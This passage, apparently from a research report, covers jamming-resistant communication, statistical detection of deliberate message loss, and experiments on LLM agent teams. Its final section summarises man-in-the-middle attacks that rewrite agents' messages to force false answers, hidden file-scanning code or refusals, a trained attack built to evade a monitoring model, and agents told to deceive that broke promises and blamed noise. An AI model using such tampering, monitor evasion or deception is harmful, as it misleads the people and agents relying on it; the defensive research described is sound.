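Alice and Bob share the burden equally when a/b = b/c. Since c = a + b, the ratio of a to b equals the ratio of b to their sum, so b/a is the golden ratio. Both exponents are then about 0.618. In the finished algorithm, the sending phase roughly triples in length each round, Bob's cost doubles, and Alice's rises by about half.

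The expected cost to Alice and to Bob is therefore at most proportional to T^0.618, plus a constant. If Carol can't interfere with Bob's requests at all, the exponent falls to 0.5. The table omits constants.

| Carol spends T | Alice and Bob each spend, if Carol can't interfere with requests (T^0.5) | Alice and Bob each spend, if she can (T^0.618) | T divided by T^0.618 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
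| 10,000 | 100 | 297 | 34 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5,107 | 196 |

The constants are not negligible. In the sending phase above, Carol had to spend 5,000 and Alice spent 200, which is nearly three times the square root of 5,000 (about 71).

### What later work improved

Gilbert, King and colleagues proved in *(Near) Optimal Resource-Competitive Broadcast with Jamming* (2014) that no algorithm can beat the exponent of 0.618 if Carol can forge Bob's messages. If Alice can recognise Bob's messages, and she and Bob accept a small chance of failure, their costs fall to about the square root of T. Bob then doesn't have to send throughout the request phase, because Alice uses the amount of noise she hears to judge whether Carol might be hiding a request.

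They also proved that the expected number of slots Alice uses, multiplied by the expected number Bob uses, must be at least about T. The two numbers can be very different. If T is 1,000,000 and Bob has mains power and can listen for 100,000 slots, the bound would allow Alice to use as few as 10.

With n receivers, the cost per device falls to roughly the square root of T/n, so 100 receivers would cut it from 1,000 to 100 when T is 1,000,000. But the full bound contains the fourth power of the logarithm of T, which could easily outweigh that reduction at this scale.

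*Fully Energy-Efficient Randomized Backoff* (Bender, Fineman and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) reports a newer result that looks much better than a square root. When many devices share one channel, each needs to send or listen only a number of times that grows as a power of the logarithm of the total number of messages and jammed slots. This is consistent with the product rule, because in the paper's model a sender learns at once whether its message got through, and the energy used to receive it isn't counted. A base station with plenty of power could do the receiving. The gain may also appear only under a great deal of jamming. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, far below its square root, which is 1,000, but the cube of 20 is 8,000.

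### How long a fixed budget can delay agreement

King and colleagues mostly count energy, while Gilbert, Guerraoui and Newport had earlier counted time in *Of Malicious Motes and Suspicious Sensors* (2006). In their game, Alice and Bob each hold a value to communicate, and a third player, Collin, can transmit β times. Alice and Bob don't know β and can't tell Collin's messages from each other's. Gilbert, Guerraoui and Newport prove that Collin can delay them for at least 2β + ½ log₂V rounds, where V is the number of possible values. With about a million possible values and a β of 100, the delay is at least 210 rounds.

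Each of Collin's transmissions wastes two rounds in the proposed protocol. Alice sends her value one bit at a time. She transmits to send a 1 and stays silent to send a 0. The next round is for objections. If Collin transmitted during Alice's silence to turn a 0 into a 1, she objects by transmitting, and she and Bob repeat both rounds. Collin can also force a repeat by faking an objection. Bob accepts the bit only when the objection round is silent.

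Alice and Bob need the other ten rounds even if Collin never transmits. If they knew that nobody would interfere, one message could carry the whole value. Since any message might be Collin's, they can rely only on the pattern of who transmits and who stays silent. Two players can produce four patterns in a round, so it takes ten rounds to distinguish about a million values. Gilbert, Guerraoui and Newport call this delay the disruption-free complexity. The possibility of interference is enough to cause it, much as a commander in the dawn stand-down might stay armed for fear of a disrupter who never touched the line.

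Authentication removes most of the jammer's advantage. If Alice and Bob can recognise each other's messages, they finish in β + 1 rounds, so the mere threat of jamming no longer slows them down. They still have to distribute keys and use computing power to check messages, which may not be worthwhile if jamming is rare and the messages are short.

Collin can delay agreement for longer when some devices may crash. If 2t + 1 devices have to agree on yes or no, and up to t of them may crash, they need at least 2β + t rounds. With 21 devices, up to ten crashes and a β of 50, Collin can hold up agreement for 110 rounds, ten of them without transmitting. Crashes alone would cause no such delay in this model, but the other devices can't tell whether Collin is impersonating a crashed device.

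Without authentication, Alice also has to be able to transmit more often than Collin. Otherwise he can imitate everything she does while sending a different value, and Bob can't tell which value is hers. King and colleagues' algorithm lets Alice get her message through with fewer resources than the jammer, Carol, because Carol can't forge the message or predict when Alice will send it.

### Assumptions that favour the defenders

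Carol would do much better if she could tell when Alice was transmitting before deciding whether to jam. King and colleagues assume that other devices are using the same channel, so Carol can sense that someone is transmitting, but finding out who it is takes about as much energy as jamming. On a quiet channel with one important message, Alice would have no other traffic to hide her transmission.

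The defence also depends on devices being able to tell noise from silence. *Contention Resolution Without Collision Detection* (2020) proves that without this ability, no algorithm can make even one successful transmission almost certain under jamming.

### When the deadline comes first

An algorithm can use little of Alice and Bob's energy and still deliver a message too late. King and colleagues give 9 millionths of a second as an example of a slot length in ordinary wireless networks, so jamming a million slots takes nine seconds. But the bound on the time until both parties finish is proportional to T^1.618, where T is the number of jammed slots. For a million jammed slots, T^1.618 is about 5.1 billion slots, or nearly 13 hours.

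Most of that wait is for confirmation. To keep the message from Bob, Carol must jam about half of each sending phase, so he receives it within a time proportional to T, here seconds or minutes. Once he has it, she can switch to forging requests in the request phases, so that Alice can't tell he has gone silent. Each forged request makes Alice go through another sending phase, which is much longer than a request phase.

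In the dawn stand-down, commander B could therefore know the plan by midnight while commander A was still waiting at breakfast time. A would do better not to wait, as with the single dawn message, unless A thought there was more than a one-in-four chance that the jammer could keep going until dawn.

A jammer who can keep going until dawn doesn't have to outlast Alice and Bob. The last six hours before dawn contain 2.4 billion slots. If Carol has enough power to jam them all, no message arrives in time and Alice and Bob can't reach agreement. They still have plenty of power left, since each has used only about 630,000 slots, or less than six seconds of radio time. If they started at noon the day before, Carol would have to jam three times as many slots.

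Using more channels would also shorten the delay, because the jammer has to spread the same budget over all of them. *Broadcasting Competitively against Adaptive Adversary in Multi-channel Radio Networks* (Chen and Zheng, 2020) gives algorithms that finish in time proportional to T/C, where C is the number of channels and T, the jammer's budget, is large. Ten channels would cut the delay to about a tenth of what it is with one.

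Alternatively, the parties can keep a slow but reliable channel in reserve. *Contention Resolution with a Fast-but-Fickle Channel* (Biswas, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) combines one with a fast channel that can disappear without warning. Its algorithm's expected finishing time is within a constant factor of what a scheduler who knew every outage in advance could achieve, although it needs some extra capacity on the fast channel. The paper is motivated by users who lose access to shared frequencies, and its outages don't respond to what the devices do, whereas a jammer's might. *Helper-Friendly Latency-Bounded Mitigation Strategies against Reactive Jamming Adversaries* (2025) considers a jammer who watches the other frequency bands for signs of a countermeasure and moves to the band where it finds one, so the parties also have to hide that they have switched.

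### When the jammer is a state

Under the golden-ratio bound, the parties can outlast a jammer that can be active in many more slots than they can. Ignoring constants again, parties that can each be active in 1,000 slots can outlast a jammer that can be active in about 71,000. With 100,000 slots each, they can outlast a jammer with about 123 million.

Theoretical work generally assumes that the jammer's energy or power is limited, but a government with transmitters on the electricity grid may have no limit that matters before the deadline. In *Making Evildoers Pay* (2012), the jammer can have far more energy than any single honest device, but at most a constant multiple of what all of them have together. In *Robust Wireless Resource Allocation Against Adversarial Jamming* (Tsoufis, Triantafyllopoulou and Moessner, 2026), the jammer has complete information about how the network has allocated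 its bandwidth, but its power is still limited.

A state may also worry more about detection than about energy. Gilbert, Guerraoui and Newport point out that continuous jamming reveals the jammer's presence and makes its transmitter easier to find and destroy. A government that wants to keep two neighbours fighting without either knowing why their messages fail might stop jamming well before it ran short of power.

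## Telling deliberate message loss from ordinary loss

When a jammer stops early to avoid discovery, its targets lose a few messages, and the loss could have several causes. Whether they should suspect a disrupter depends less on how many messages they lost than on how often similar losses occur without interference.

### What three missing messages show

Suppose commander B expects a short message from commander A every hour, and three in a row fail to arrive. Before the losses, B thought there was a 0.01 chance of a disrupter who blocks everything. Without a disrupter, the line loses each message independently with probability 0.1, so it loses three in a row with probability 0.001. After the losses, B's probability of a disrupter should be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.91.

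Suppose the line also fails completely 2 percent of the time, for many hours at a stretch. The chance of three straight losses without a disrupter is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, and the probability of a disrupter is only about 0.32.

| Straight losses | Probability of a disrupter if losses are independent | Probability if the line also has outages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
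| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| 10 | Above 0.999 | 0.34 |

In the middle column, each lost message multiplies the odds of a disrupter by ten. In the right-hand column, all the losses together can multiply the odds by at most 50, because an outage explains a hundred missing messages as easily as three. B's probability that there is a disrupter therefore never rises above 0.34, however many messages are lost.

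The result also depends on how likely B thought a disrupter was before any messages were lost. If someone has threatened to wreck the stand-down, B might start at 0.1 instead of 0.01, and three lost messages would then raise the probability to 0.84, even allowing for outages. B can estimate the outage rate from old records, but must rely mostly on judgement for the chance of a disrupter tonight.

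To get past 0.34, B needs evidence that a disrupter would produce and an outage would not.

### Checking a radio's signal against its deliveries

On a radio link, that evidence may be noise. Xu, Trappe and colleagues (2005), in *The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks*, built four jammers out of small sensor radios and tested them on a sender and receiver 30 inches apart:

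- The constant jammer transmits random bits without a break.
- The deceptive jammer transmits a stream of normal-looking data, so other devices keep listening and never get to send.
- The random jammer alternates between jamming and sleeping.
- The reactive jammer stays silent until it senses a transmission, then transmits over it.

The reactive jammer was the hardest to notice. When the jammer was about 39 inches away, the sender transmitted at least 99 percent of its packets normally, but none arrived.

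No single measurement was enough to identify jamming. Average signal strength was about the same under constant jamming as when an honest device sent at full speed, and under reactive jamming it resembled that of normal traffic. Measuring how long a device waited for a free channel also failed to detect reactive jamming, because a reactive jammer leaves the channel free until someone uses it.

The share of packets delivered was a better sign of jamming. About 78 percent of packets arrived even when other devices overloaded the channel, while any of the four jammers could cut the figure to almost zero from close range. But the share also drops to zero when the sender runs out of battery or moves out of range.

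Xu and colleagues therefore checked delivery rates against signal strength. If a device's delivery rate is poor from every neighbour, it measures the signal strength. A weak signal is consistent with a distant or dead neighbour. Packets should arrive when the signal is strong, so if they are still failing, someone is probably jamming. To find the normal range, they moved the sender and receiver apart without a jammer and recorded which delivery rates went with which signal strengths. All four jammers produced readings outside that range.

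Listening for noise could tell commander B whether someone is jamming the messages. Suppose strong noise accompanies 95 percent of losses from jamming but only 5 percent of ordinary losses. Hearing it after three losses would raise the probability of a disrupter from 0.32 to 0.90. But B needs readings from a time when nobody was jamming for comparison, and this method can't detect a cut cable or a telegraph clerk who withholds a message, because neither makes noise.

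### Predicting how many packets congestion should lose

A router, the machine that passes packets along a computer network, can also drop packets silently. Routers do this routinely, since each holds waiting packets in a queue and discards new arrivals when the queue is full. Someone who has taken over a router can hide deliberate drops among these ordinary losses.

*Detecting Malicious Packet Losses* (Mızrak, Savage and Marzullo, 2009) describes a way to work out which losses congestion could explain, whereas the usual defence was to raise an alarm when losses exceeded a fixed rate. A router's neighbours record every packet that enters or leaves it, along with the packet's size and the time. They can use these records to reconstruct how full the router's queue was at any moment. If a packet disappeared when the queue had room for it, congestion is unlikely to explain the loss.

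The reconstructed queue length is slightly off because clocks are not perfectly synchronized and processing delays vary. In the test network, the queue held 75,000 bytes, most packets were 1,500 bytes, and the error had a standard deviation of 1,750 bytes. A single loss raised an alarm only at 99.9 percent confidence, which required about 5,400 bytes of spare room, or 3.1 standard deviations. A router can avoid this alarm by dropping packets only when the queue is at least 95 percent full, which leaves at most 2,250 bytes to spare after counting a typical packet. A second test catches such a router by averaging the spare room over several losses, so that chance errors tend to cancel out and any steady excess remains.

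Both tests worked in the experiments. In one attack, the router dropped packets from two chosen file transfers when the queue was at least 90 percent full. The overall loss rate fell from 2.1 percent before the attack to 1.7 percent during it, so no fixed threshold on that rate could have revealed the attack. In another, the router dropped only the packets that open a new connection. Four of the five losses raised an alarm. The fifth happened when the queue was almost full, and it looked like ordinary congestion loss.

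Mızrak and colleagues recorded ten false alarms in about 4,000 one-second rounds without an attack. Because the rounds were so short, even a false alarm rate of a quarter of one percent meant one roughly every seven minutes.

They also considered routers that discard some packets at random before the queue is full. For these routers, they checked whether the losses fell evenly on everyone using the router. An attacker who dropped just 5 percent of the packets in a few chosen transfers didn't disturb the overall pattern, but was detected because those transfers lost more than their share.

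The method needs a network whose routers share clocks, keys and records, which normally means one organisation runs it. Two hostile governments are unlikely to have such a network between them.

### What recent detectors achieve

Mobile phone networks already collect the measurements a jamming detector needs. Gopal, Cintrón and Rouil (2026), in *O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity*, tested detectors on about 25 hours of recordings from a 5G test network, with a jammer switching on and off. Their method combines three simple statistical tests and can run without examples of past attacks. They compared it with ten machine-learning models that require labelled training examples.

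The last column below assumes that jamming affects 1 percent of samples, as in B's original estimate.

| Detector | Jammed samples caught | Clean samples wrongly flagged | Share of flagged samples that are really jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests, no examples | 97.1% | 17.6% | 5% |
| Statistical tests, tuned on examples | 99.2% | 4.3% | 19% |
| Best conventional model, trained on other recordings | 96.6% | 2.2% | 31% |
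| Best neural network, trained on other recordings | 95.8% | 5.0% | 16% |

All of these catch nearly all the jamming, but most of their alarms would be false because clean samples outnumber jammed ones by 99 to 1. The trained models' scores are probably a little too high, since the paper reports whichever model scored highest on each test recording.

Trained models can also miss most of the jamming. Gopal and colleagues tested models on a recording with jamming bursts of varying length. The best conventional model trained only on part of that recording caught 29 percent of the jammed samples in the rest. When they trained the models on the other seven recordings instead, the best one caught 98 percent.

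A month later the same team reported far fewer false alarms, though it counted them differently. In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Jamming Detection in 5G Open RAN* (Gopal, Cintrón and Rouil, 2026), a false alarm is a whole stretch of flagged samples that doesn't overlap any real jamming. An updated version of the statistical method caught 97.8 percent of jamming bursts, with 0.3 false alarms per 1,000 samples. The network produced about one sample a second, so this is about one false alarm an hour.

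Whether that is good enough depends on how rare jamming is. In these recordings, the jammer was active for 20 to 59 percent of the samples. If a real jammer appeared on one night in a hundred, an operator would face more than 800 false alarms for each night with jamming. The detector also analysed complete recordings after the event, and nobody has yet tested it live. *JamShield* (2025) criticises current methods more broadly for often relying on simulated data or on limited recordings that don't represent real networks.

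Operators who have never knowingly been jammed also can't measure how many attacks a detector misses. The benchmark paper tried scoring detectors by how confident and how continuous their alarms were. One neural network scored a high 0.80 on a recording where it caught only 5 of 3,291 jammed samples, because its few alarms were very confident. Gopal and colleagues conclude that such scores can be trusted only alongside an estimate of how common jamming is, which B had to supply by judgement.

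### Tests that two parties can run themselves

Two commanders, or two AI agents, usually can't inspect the routers between them. But they can choose what they send and compare what arrives.

One way to test for deliberate loss is to mix important messages with dummies. Suppose A sends 20 of each in random order, and 8 important messages and 2 dummies go missing. If both kinds are equally likely to be lost, the chance that at least 8 of the 10 lost messages are important is about 3 percent. A and B don't need to know the normal loss rate to use this test, and an outage should affect both kinds about equally.

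The test fails if the disrupter drops both kinds of message because it can't or doesn't bother to tell them apart. The test also needs quite a few important messages, and there may be only one.

Dummies can also measure a line's overall loss rate, but only if they are impossible to recognise. Goldberg, Xiao and colleagues (2014), in *Path-Quality Monitoring in the Presence of Adversaries*, point out that a network can give well-known test packets perfect service while it degrades everything else. Diaz, Halpin and Kiayias (2024), in *Decentralized Reliability Estimation for Low-Latency Mixnets*, compare their solution to "secret shoppers" who visit a store to check on its employees. Their measurement packets look like all other packets on the network, and the participants don't reveal which ones they were until afterwards.

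The error in such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of dummies. If the true loss rate is 10 percent, an estimate from 100 dummies will usually be within 6 percentage points of it, and getting within 2 points takes almost 900. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't reveal a disrupter who stops one crucial message in ten thousand, because that changes the loss rate by a hundredth of a percentage point.

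A and B can also switch routes. If three messages fail on each of two routes, and the routes have independent outages, the probability of a disrupter rises from 0.32 to about 0.96. But if both routes run through the same building, one power cut could cause all six failures, and the probability stays at 0.32. If the second route works, the message gets through, but B learns little about why the first failed, because an ordinary fault there would look the same as a disrupter who controlled only that route.

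A third approach is to compare logs. If A numbers the messages, B can see a gap as soon as a later one arrives. But losing the final message leaves no gap, because nothing comes after it. In *Ordered Chaos* (2026), which deals with this problem in computer networks, the sender follows the last packet with a small probe, but the probe can also be lost.

For heavy traffic, Goldberg and colleagues found a way to compare logs without exchanging them. A and B share a secret key, and each keeps a short row of counters that start at zero. For every packet, the key determines one counter and whether to add 1 to it or subtract 1. Both sides make the same change for each packet that arrives intact, so those packets cancel out when one row is subtracted from the other. Each missing packet adds 1 or -1 to one of the differences. The sum of the squares of these differences is a good estimate of how many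 packets went missing. For ten million packets, the counters take up at most 600 bytes.

Comparing logs of what was sent and received shows reliably that packets failed to arrive, but not why. Goldberg and colleagues don't try to distinguish malicious loss from congestion, because an adversary can always drop packets in a way that looks like congestion. An adversary can also make a good route look bad by blocking the receiver's reports. And if the two sides compare logs the day after a failed stand-down, they may learn what happened too late to use it.

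The timing of the packets that arrive can also help distinguish deliberate loss from congestion. In *Detecting malicious packet dropping using traffic patterns in MANET*, Rao and Kesidis suggest that the sender transmit in a controlled pattern, so that the receiver can judge how congested the relays are from the gaps between packets. If many packets are missing but the timing of the rest shows little congestion, congestion is an unlikely cause of the loss. A disrupter could respond by delaying the packets it lets through to imitate congestion.

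### A disrupter who imitates a bad line

The methods described so far are easier to apply when the disrupter drops many messages. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Routing Vulnerabilities and Defense Strategies in IoT Networks* (2024), a survey of attacks on networks of small devices, describes compromised devices that forward most packets, drop a selected few and adjust the drop rate to avoid notice.

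In the extreme case, an attack leaves the statistics unchanged. In *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* (2020), an attack is "strictly stealthy" if no detector raises an alarm more often during the attack than without one. For other attacks, the speed of detection depends on relative entropy, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. If a line normally loses a share q of messages but loses a share r when a disrupter is present, each message sent during the disruption adds on average r ln(r/q) + (1 - r) ln((1 - r)/(1 - q)) to the log odds that a disrupter is present.

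The table shows how many messages it takes on average, with q at 0.1, to multiply those odds by 1,000, as three straight losses did in the first calculation. The last column shows what the disrupter gives up in return if it drops messages at random.

| Share lost with the disrupter | Messages needed to multiply the odds by 1,000 | Chance that at least one of three copies arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0% |
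| 50% | 14 | 87.5% |
| 20% | 156 | 99.2% |
| 11% | About 12,800 | 99.9% |

A disrupter that raises the loss rate only from 10 to 11 percent is almost impossible to detect but does almost no harm. If A and B send every message three times, they don't need to know the disrupter exists.

Counting lost messages no longer exposes the disrupter if it can recognise the message that matters. Suppose A sends 100 messages, three of which are copies of the dawn message. The disrupter drops those three and leaves the rest to ordinary loss, so about 13 go missing instead of 10. With a standard deviation of 3, that difference wouldn't look suspicious. The commanders' best protection is to make all their messages look alike, with the same length, the same encryption and a regular schedule, so that the disrupter can't tell which ones to drop.

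The disrupter could instead imitate an outage by cutting the line completely at the critical hour. If the line is normally down 2 percent of the time, one such cut raises the probability of a disrupter to 0.34 at most. A disrupter can probably do this once without being identified, which may be all it needs. If the line fails at two separate critical moments, which would happen by chance only once in 2,500 cases, the probability rises to about 0.96. The commanders should still be careful about what they infer from a second failure, because lines fail more often in a crisis, when everyone is using them and some of the equipment may have been bombed.

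### Who caused the loss

Even convincing evidence that a loss was deliberate may not identify the culprit. When a packet disappears between two routers, the first may have failed to send it, or the second may have received it but reported that it didn't. Mızrak and colleagues' method therefore attributes the loss to the link between them, and Goldberg and colleagues note that, in general, no method can locate a fault more precisely than this.

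One remedy is to ask witnesses. *Lacan* (2026), a design for anonymous networks, has a verifier ask every relay on a route whether it forwarded a particular packet and accept the majority's answer. This works if most relays are honest. It would help two governments only if they could agree on relays that both trusted.

The witnesses can also have their own motives. Diaz and colleagues consider relays that drop packets to make a neighbour look unreliable, and design the scoring so that the saboteur's score falls as much as the victim's. In Mızrak and colleagues' network, a router that falsely accuses a neighbour only cuts itself off from that neighbour's traffic. Governments that make false accusations don't reliably face any such penalty.

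So far, commander B has assumed that A sent the hourly messages. Suppose B thinks there is a 3 percent chance that A sent nothing and will later claim otherwise, perhaps to have an excuse for staying armed. After three silent hours on the line with outages, the probabilities are about 0.17 for a disrupter, 0.33 for ordinary loss and 0.50 for A faking. Noise on the radio would make ordinary loss less likely, but A could be producing the noise. Even if B located the transmitter, B would still have to work out who had ordered its use.

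A has the same problem with B. A signed receipt proves that B received a message, but B can't prove that a message never came. The methods of Mızrak and colleagues and of Goldberg and colleagues both assume honest endpoints, which is reasonable for a company monitoring the connection to its own branch office but not for two enemies trying to arrange a stand-down. A disrupter may not mind if the two sides discover that the loss was deliberate, as long as each blames the other.

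## Experiments on AI agents whose messages are altered or lost

Researchers have barely tested whether AI agents would blame each other for a lost message. Most experiments on agents' messages involve tampering. In those experiments, a program that rewrote the messages reaching a single agent could often control what the whole team produced. The few experiments on lost or late messages mostly use teams working on a shared task, whose members have no reason to distrust each other.

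### How agents' messages travel

An AI agent in these experiments is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools such as a web browser. Agents cooperate by sending each other text. When one agent finishes a step, ordinary software copies its output into the next agent's input. If the agents run on different machines, the text crosses a network.

Any program on the path between two agents can read a message, change it or fail to pass it on. If messages were encrypted and signed, the program could only block or delay them. But Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* that agents often exchange messages without rigorous checks on who sent them and whether they have been changed.

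An altered message may not trigger an error message. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents send each other ordinary language with no guaranteed format, so the software can't reject a message for having the wrong form. If a message is unclear, agents may make up the missing details, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

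### Rewriting the messages to one agent

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, placed a hostile program between one agent and the rest of its team, an attack they call Agent-in-the-Middle. The program used its own language model to read and replace the messages the target agent received. It could not alter the agents themselves or any other messages, and it had information about the team's task but not about how the team was organised.

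They built the teams with two common toolkits, AutoGen and Camel, and ran most of them on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The teams answered biology and physics questions and solved programming problems. In one version of the attack, the program tried to get a particular wrong output, such as a false answer or an extra function that scanned the names of a user's files. In the other, it tried to make the team refuse the task. These are the success rates for AutoGen teams on the biology questions and one of the two sets of programming problems:

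| How the agents were connected | False answer, biology | Extra function, programming | Refusal, biology | Refusal, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| In a tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% | 83.9% |
| Everyone to everyone | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| At random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% | 84.9% |

In a chain, everything the last agent learns has passed through the target. When all the agents could talk to each other, the others had a chance to challenge a strange answer, and the attack on biology answers worked less than half as often as in a chain. Discussion did little against the extra function, probably because the code still solved its intended problem. It also did little against refusal, which is a problem for a stand-down because a disrupter who wants the fighting to continue only needs an agent that declines to act.

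The success rate also depended heavily on which agent was targeted. In the fully connected team, where the agents spoke in a fixed order, rewriting the messages to the second agent produced a false biology answer 43.9 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the third agent, which spoke last. The disrupter in the dawn stand-down similarly gained by targeting the final confirmation.

He, Lin and colleagues also attacked two systems that imitate software companies. In MetaGPT, which is organised as a chain, the attack worked at least 75 percent of the time whichever agent they chose. In ChatDev it never worked through the chief executive or product officer agents, but it worked 45 to 69 percent of the time through the technology officer and the programmer, who take part in the coding. ChatDev specifies what each phase of work must produce, which gives an attacker less freedom. Two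 rivals could restrict an attacker in the same way by limiting their messages to a few fixed forms.

### Small changes over several rounds

Agent-in-the-Middle relies on open persuasion, which a monitor can spot. Yan and colleagues trained an attacking model that spread its changes over several rounds, kept each altered message close to the original in meaning and wording, and sometimes left a message unchanged to avoid detection. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, which also inspected every message for signs of tampering.

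Across six kinds of task and three ways of connecting the agents, the patient attack achieved its goal 72 to 95 percent of the time. Its stealth score, which depends on how the inspecting model judged the messages, was 68 to 83 percent. In the same tests, the version of Agent-in-the-Middle designed to produce a particular output succeeded 48 to 82 percent of the time, with stealth scores of 30 to 49 percent. Without training, the patient attack succeeded about a third of the time.

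The comparison makes the new attack look somewhat better than it is, because the trained model chose its own goal for each task and could pick something achievable. Someone trying to wreck a stand-down has to change whether two particular parties act, though a small edit may be enough. Changing "dawn" to "noon" leaves a message almost identical to the original, so a check for large changes in meaning or wording might well miss it.

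### Scoring how far to trust each message

One defence is to score every message before an agent acts on it. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, score messages for six faults: factual errors, contradictions, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor writing. They take the scores from a language model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text affects the output. On physics questions, with four agents all connected to one another, this method caught 85 percent of the messages altered by the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, compared with 54 percent when a model was asked to rate the messages. The method reduced how often the attack made the team refuse from 94.6 percent of the time to 23.5 percent.

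The filter also flagged 9.6 percent of messages when nobody was attacking. If a disrupter altered one message in a hundred, only about 8 percent of the flagged messages would be altered ones. Jamming detectors have the same problem when jamming is rare.

He, Dai and colleagues also removed any agent if the filter flagged more than 80 percent of its messages over the latest 20 questions. In their tests, this rule caught every agent it was meant to catch and no others, and it cut the success rate of the refusal attack on the same team to 1.4 percent. But when a program rewrites messages in transit, the rule expels an honest agent for messages it didn't write. A team of four can continue without that agent, but if one of two negotiators expels the other, the talks end, as the disrupter intended.

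Checking for the six faults is also a poor way to detect forgery. A forged message such as "The stand-down has moved to noon" may be clear, relevant and well written, and the recipient has no independent source to check it against. A valid signature would be much better evidence that a message is genuine. The four attacks in these tests did not include Yan and colleagues' gradual attack, which aims to produce messages without obvious faults.

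### Messages that never arrive

We can't infer from success rates for tampering how agents respond when messages disappear, because an altered message gives the recipient false information, while a missing one leaves the recipient to work out what the silence means. Few studies of language-model agents test message loss alone, but there is older work on agents trained by trial and error to play team games. *MUTE* (2026) compares several such training methods and finds that win rates on some tasks collapsed once more than 20 to 30 percent of messages were lost.

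In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest study so far of language-model agents whose messages are altered or lost. They ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, such as using websites and repairing software, with three models from DeepSeek and Qwen. In most runs they dropped, delayed, shortened, corrupted or replayed a message. They planned these faults in advance rather than having an adversary choose which message to disrupt.

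Teams with a second route for their findings completed 53 percent of tasks despite the faults, compared with about 3 percent for teams with only one route. Almost all of this advantage came when faults occurred late in the work, as one agent was passing the evidence it had gathered to the agents that would check it and decide. The second route still delivered the evidence if that message disappeared, but it made almost no difference when the fault came earlier, because both routes then depended on the same missing information. Switching to a different model fixed at most 4.5 percent of failed runs, while adding the second route fixed 19 to 27 percent.

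The 3 percent figure somewhat understates how well the single-route teams did, because a run could count as a failure if the evidence had not arrived, even when the final answer was right.

When a whole message went missing, there was usually an immediate sign of trouble. When a request was lost, only 2.3 percent of the resulting failures were silent, meaning that the team carried on with no immediate signal that anything was wrong. When evidence was lost on its way to the deciding agent, none of the failures were silent. But when part of a message was missing, 76.2 percent were. A disrupter might therefore do better to delete a clause than a whole message. If B receives "we will stand down at dawn" without the words "provided your northern units have left", nothing in the message shows that a condition was removed.

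Zhou and colleagues also tested a protection that checks the evidence and fetches it again if it finds a problem. Teams with one route recovered in all 18 runs when the fault hit only the first delivery, and in none when it hit the replacement too. Teams with two routes recovered even then, but failed in all 18 runs when the fault hit every route. A disrupter who also disrupted the backup channel would deliberately create a fault on every route.

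### Whom the agents blame

The agents in these experiments were never asked whether a faulty channel, their partner or a third party had caused a problem. The best available evidence on this is what agents wrote about their partners in two experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. But unlike in the stand-down game, each does better still by defecting while the other cooperates.

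Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had pairs of agents play for 60 seconds, choosing every second whether to cooperate or defect. Both agents in a pair ran on either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, and their instructions mentioned the delay. Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues think that a moderate delay encouraged defection because punishment came late, while a long delay also interrupted cycles of defection and retaliation. The short games may have contributed to the recovery, since a 20-second delay leaves time for only about three reactions.

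In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent defected, saw no response and wrote of its partner: "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience." It then defected again. The agent had been told about the delay, but it treated the silence as evidence of its partner's character. An agent could make the same mistake during a stand-down and read a late confirmation as reluctance.

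*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared pairs of agents that could send messages with pairs that could not. All the agents ran on Gemma 3 12B and played 30 rounds, and in each round the software had a one-in-ten chance of reversing an agent's choice. In one game without messages, a few defections grew into a feud. By round 20 each agent had concluded that the other "is unlikely to return to a cooperative strategy", and they defected until the end. In a similar game with messages, one agent told the other it hoped they could both cooperate again, and they soon did.

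After both agents had defected, an agent with no instructions to deceive returned to cooperation with probability 0.22 if it could send messages and 0.09 if it could not. If these probabilities stayed constant, returning would take about 5 rounds with messages and 11 without. This suggests that blocking messages could prolong a conflict that began by accident. But the agents without messages knew that nobody could send any, so silence gave them no reason for suspicion. Losing a message they expected might have had a different effect.

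The channel also helped agents that were told to deceive. They broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1 percent for neutral agents. If both kinds made promises equally often, a promise would meet the stand-down game's threshold of 0.75 only if fewer than about 29 percent of partners were deceivers. Some deceivers claimed that a deliberate defection was one of the random reversals, much as a government that never sent an order might claim that a jammer had blocked it.

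In a second game, four agents shared a resource that some of them had to maintain. A deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them. By contrast, messages had helped the honest players more when people played on a network with hidden adversaries. The games differed, but it would be unsafe to assume that an open channel always favours honest players.

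### A game close to the stand-down game

In a stag hunt, players gain most if enough of them choose the risky action. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of two, three or five agents play this game. They tested seven models, and all agents in a group ran on the same model. An agent that hunted stag received 4 if enough others joined in and 0 if they did not, while an agent that hunted hare always received 2. With two players, the threshold belief is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.75 in the stand-down game.

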